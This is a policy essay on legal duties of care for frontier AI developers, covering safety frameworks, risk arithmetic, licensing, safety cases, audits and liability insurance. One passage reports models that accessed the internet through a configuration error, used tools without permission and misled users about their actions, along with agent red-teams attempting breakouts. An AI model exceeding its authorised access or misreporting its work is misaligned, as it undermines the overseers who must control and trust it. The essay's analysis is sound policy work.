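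Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get the impression that the pledge was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic replying to it recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees explicitly described the policy as binding.

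Williams and Freund at first viewed the change rather negatively but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it will not keep. They also welcome the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess the overall risk every three to six months and explain why it decided to proceed. But they believe the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that competitors will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

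Another problem is how a developer measures its share of the risk. Under the new policy, Anthropic may base a decision partly on marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what other developers' models already pose, if its board and a separate oversight trust approve the report. Several developers could each correctly conclude that their own model adds little risk, even as the total keeps growing.

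The episode is strong evidence against relying on voluntary promises, since Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind and still would not keep the promise alone. It is weaker evidence against a legal duty, which would also bind competitors within the law's reach. But the law would have to define adequate care by something other than industry practice. The established findings of science, the standard used in the Mercier ruling, would be better, although science has established less about AI than about medicine. Competition can also raise standards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards, but only if it can do so at a comparable cost.

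### Consulting everyone

Due diligence requires a company to consult the people it may harm. For a garment factory, these are a few hundred workers, who know whether the exits are locked. An AI catastrophe could affect everyone, including people who never use AI and people not yet born. A developer cannot consult them all, and most of them could not help it find the danger, because few people know whether a model could help design a pathogen.

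Consultation serves two purposes, gathering information about the danger and deciding whether to accept the risk, and different people can fulfil each. Outside experts and the developer's own employees can provide the information. The EU directive already points companies to experts when they cannot properly consult the affected people. But experts have no authority to accept a risk on behalf of everyone else. An elected legislature has a better claim to do so, which is another reason not to let the developer set the limit.

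### What a 90% success rate leaves

An invented example shows how much risk can remain despite a good process. A developer releases 20 models, each of which would have a 1% chance of causing a disaster if nobody checked it. The developer's process catches 90% of the cases that would end in disaster, which reduces the risk to 0.1% per release. If the releases are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999<sup>20</sup>, or about 2%, compared with about 18% without the process.

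A duty that prevented nine in ten fires across thousands of factories would be well worth having. It would save most of the people at risk, and inspectors could learn from the remaining fires what to fix. A 2% chance of mass death is harder to accept, because there would be no other cases in which to apply lessons from the failure.

The figure of 2% also depends on assumptions that may be too favourable.

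| Assumption | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| The original example | 2% |
| The danger before checks doubles after every five releases | 7% |
| The developer releases one in five of the dangerous models it catches | 5.5% |
| Five developers each release 20 models | 9.5% |

Independence is the hardest assumption to defend, because a developer may use similar tests for each model and so miss the same danger every time. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the process would catch every disaster and a 10% chance that it would catch none. On average it still catches 90%, and overall risk is still about 2%, but the developer might be facing the full 18% without knowing it. Ten releases without a disaster would only lower the probability that the process catches nothing from 10% to about 9%, so a good record provides little reassurance.

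The example makes another unstated assumption about the size of the disaster. Barrett and colleagues warn of correlated failures, in which AI systems break down across many high-stakes uses at once. The example also counts only releases, although a model can cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it.

Finally, nobody can measure the 1% or the 90%. Even 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than 0.1% per release would require about 3,000 releases without a disaster. The 1% and 90% can illustrate how small risks add up, but a regulator cannot use them to judge how dangerous any actual developer is.

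### Whether the duty can require a company to stop

A duty of care can require someone not to act. If every available operation would probably kill the patient and none is worth that risk, a competent doctor does not operate. Similarly, a developer would breach a duty of adequate care by releasing a model that no competent developer would release.

Under a purely procedural duty, a developer has to stop only if its own framework requires it. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared three company policies and found that all of them set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. But a company can easily remove such a condition from a voluntary policy, as Anthropic's rewrite shows. The EU's code of practice is tied to law, unlike those policies, but its requirement to stop is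 only as strict as the developer's own definition of acceptable risk.

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are evidence that a company will sometimes stop training over safety concerns. *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks after finding safety risks in its next model, Astra. It paused again in September when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026), OpenAI tightened its security, had teams of AI agents try to break out, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October.

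It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a day before its annual developer conference. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had not quite met the bar for "staying within scope and authorisation", as quoted in The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*. The fault arose partly because OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and not to give up easily when it met an obstacle, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). In testing, it sometimes tried to use a tool or service without proper permission. It was also more likely to mislead users about what it had done.

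The cancellation is evidence that an internal process can stop a release. Tests found a problem beforehand, and OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of it. However, OpenAI applied its own standards and decided for itself when to resume training. It may also use the cancelled model as a basis for training later ones. That is reasonable if it can correct the fault, but it means the cancellation stopped one version without stopping further development based on it.

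A court would struggle to order such a stop. In the Shell case, the Dutch appeal judges would not order the company to cut emissions by a set percentage without scientific agreement on the figure. If members of the public asked a judge to halt an AI model, the judge would have even less agreement to rely on. A duty of adequate care can therefore require a developer to stop in principle, but in practice it needs a defined limit and someone with the power to enforce it.

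### Thresholds, safety cases, licences and audits

Several proposed additions would supply what a process duty lacks. They address different weaknesses, so legislators could combine them.

| Addition | What it would change | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Outside risk threshold | The developer would no longer choose its own limit | A way to estimate the risk, or a dangerous capability that a test can detect |
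| Safety case | The developer would have to show that the model is safe enough | Reviewers able to find errors in the argument |
| Licence | The developer could not proceed without permission | A regulator with expert staff and the independence to refuse |
| Independent audit | Someone else would check the developer's claims | Access to the model, and auditors who do not depend on the developer for work |
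| Strict liability with insurance | The developer would pay for harm even if it had been careful | Victims who can sue and insurers who can pay |

The law could set the threshold as a probability. If a legislature allowed no more than a 0.01% chance of disaster per release, the developer in the example would exceed the limit tenfold. Nobody can measure such a probability reliably today, but a developer would at least have to state an estimate and defend it. The law could instead name a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, and prescribe what a developer must do when a model has it. Testing for a capability is easier than measuring the probability of disaster, though Anthropic's experience suggests the results will often be unclear.

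A safety case makes the developer responsible for persuading others that its system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, which would cover dangers that arise before release.

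For example, a developer might argue that a model cannot help anyone make a pathogen because it lacks some of the necessary knowledge and because filters block dangerous answers. The developer would have to give evidence for each claim, and a reviewer could look for questions that get past the filters. Without that evidence, the developer could not proceed. A safety case requirement is therefore harder to meet with a list of completed steps, but a well-written argument can still be wrong. Anthropic has moved away from promising a safety case unilaterally. Its old policy required an "affirmative case" once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The new policy only recommends that developers across the industry provide a "strong argument" at certain thresholds.

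An independent audit can reveal such errors, but only if the auditor examines the danger itself, as the disasters in Karachi and Brumadinho showed. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations can carry out broad outside reviews. In April 2026 it gave its oversight trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. This makes the reviewers more independent of management, but the trust is still part of Anthropic's own governance.

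A licence would make the biggest difference, because the developer would have to wait until a regulator agreed. A nuclear operator, for example, needs permission before it runs a reactor and has to give the regulator a detailed safety analysis. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can estimate much of a reactor's risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but have no equivalent figures for the parts of an AI model. Developers also produce new models much faster than companies build reactors. A regulator without enough experts might approve everything or delay harmless models for months. The regulator would also have to license some training and internal use, since a licence for release alone would come too late if a model escaped during a test.

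Coglianese and Crum are generally sceptical of fixed rules, but they accept that targeted ones can work alongside management duties where a problem is well understood. Under that approach, a developer could manage most harms under an ordinary process duty and need a licence only for models above a defined level of danger. This division seems the most sensible because licensing would delay few models and the regulator could concentrate its experts on those.

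### Strict liability and insurance

Weil would use tort law to make developers bear the cost of the risks they create. His proposals, summarised in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), combine strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes requiring insurance for training advanced systems as well as deploying them.

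Strict liability avoids some of the difficulty of verifying safeguards, because victims need not prove that a safeguard was inadequate. It also gives developers a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought of, since they must pay for all the harm they cause. But a developer pays only if the harm occurs and someone can sue. Weil therefore wants punitive damages in smaller accidents to reflect the catastrophe that could have happened. For example, an AI agent might cause €10 million of damage through conduct that also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing €10 trillion. The expected cost of that disaster is €1 billion, so a court could increase the award by up to €1 billion.

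The weakness of that calculation is that it requires estimating the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. The Institute for Law & AI's commentary on punitive damages concedes that this is "a formidable epistemic challenge". Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. The damages would do the most good in cases where the same precaution would have reduced both risks.

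Insurance is meant to ensure that a developer can pay for harm it causes, and it gives insurers a reason to inspect the developer. But Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance alone is unlikely to make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause. A developer that does not have to pay for a harm has little reason to insure against it. Reti and Weil (2026) add in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* that traditional insurance cannot handle the most extreme risks. They suggest catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest but lose them their money if a specified disaster happens. The interest that investors demanded would then show how dangerous they thought a developer was. This could work for a disaster that leaves financial markets intact, but the interest would be much less informative about one that destroyed them,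 because investors would lose their money whether or not they had bought the bonds.

Geistfeld (2026) objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it increased their insurance costs by more than the added safety was worth. The objection is serious for ordinary accidents, for which people can often buy their own insurance. It is weaker for mass death, where insurance would leave most victims no better off.

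Nuclear law is again a precedent. In many countries, only the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident, regardless of fault, and it must carry insurance. Victims therefore know whom to sue, and insurers have a reason to monitor the plant. Many countries also cap the operator's liability, so the operator does not pay for damage above the cap. To prevent that damage, governments also license the plants. Liability could likewise make AI developers more careful about disasters they could pay for, but only a rule that applies beforehand can address disasters too large for anyone to pay for.

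### Compliance and responsibility for the remaining risk

A developer that has met a duty of adequate care has done what a competent developer would have done with the knowledge available. If the law is purely procedural, compliance shows less, perhaps only that the developer published a framework and followed it. Neither kind of compliance establishes that the remaining risk is small. The developer in the example could have met its duty at every release and still exposed the public to a 2% chance of disaster.

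The comparison with the doctor also fails on consent and benefit. A patient learns about the risks of an operation, agrees to them and hopes to benefit, so it is fair that the patient bears the risk that remains after careful treatment. Most people whom an AI catastrophe could kill have not agreed to the risk, and some may gain little from the model. Proper care might be a good answer to a claim that the developer was negligent, but it does not explain why the developer was entitled to expose those people to the risk.

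Under the Guiding Principles, a company that has taken care can still be responsible for harm it causes. This principle is harder to apply to a catastrophe, because a remedy may be impossible, but the developer would still have caused the harm. If a legislature had set the limit on acceptable risk and a regulator had approved the safety case, the state would share responsibility for accepting the risk. The developer would remain responsible for the honesty of its evidence and for acting on anything it learned later. If the developer had set the limit itself, it would be responsible for deciding to accept the risk for everyone else, however carefully it had followed the process.
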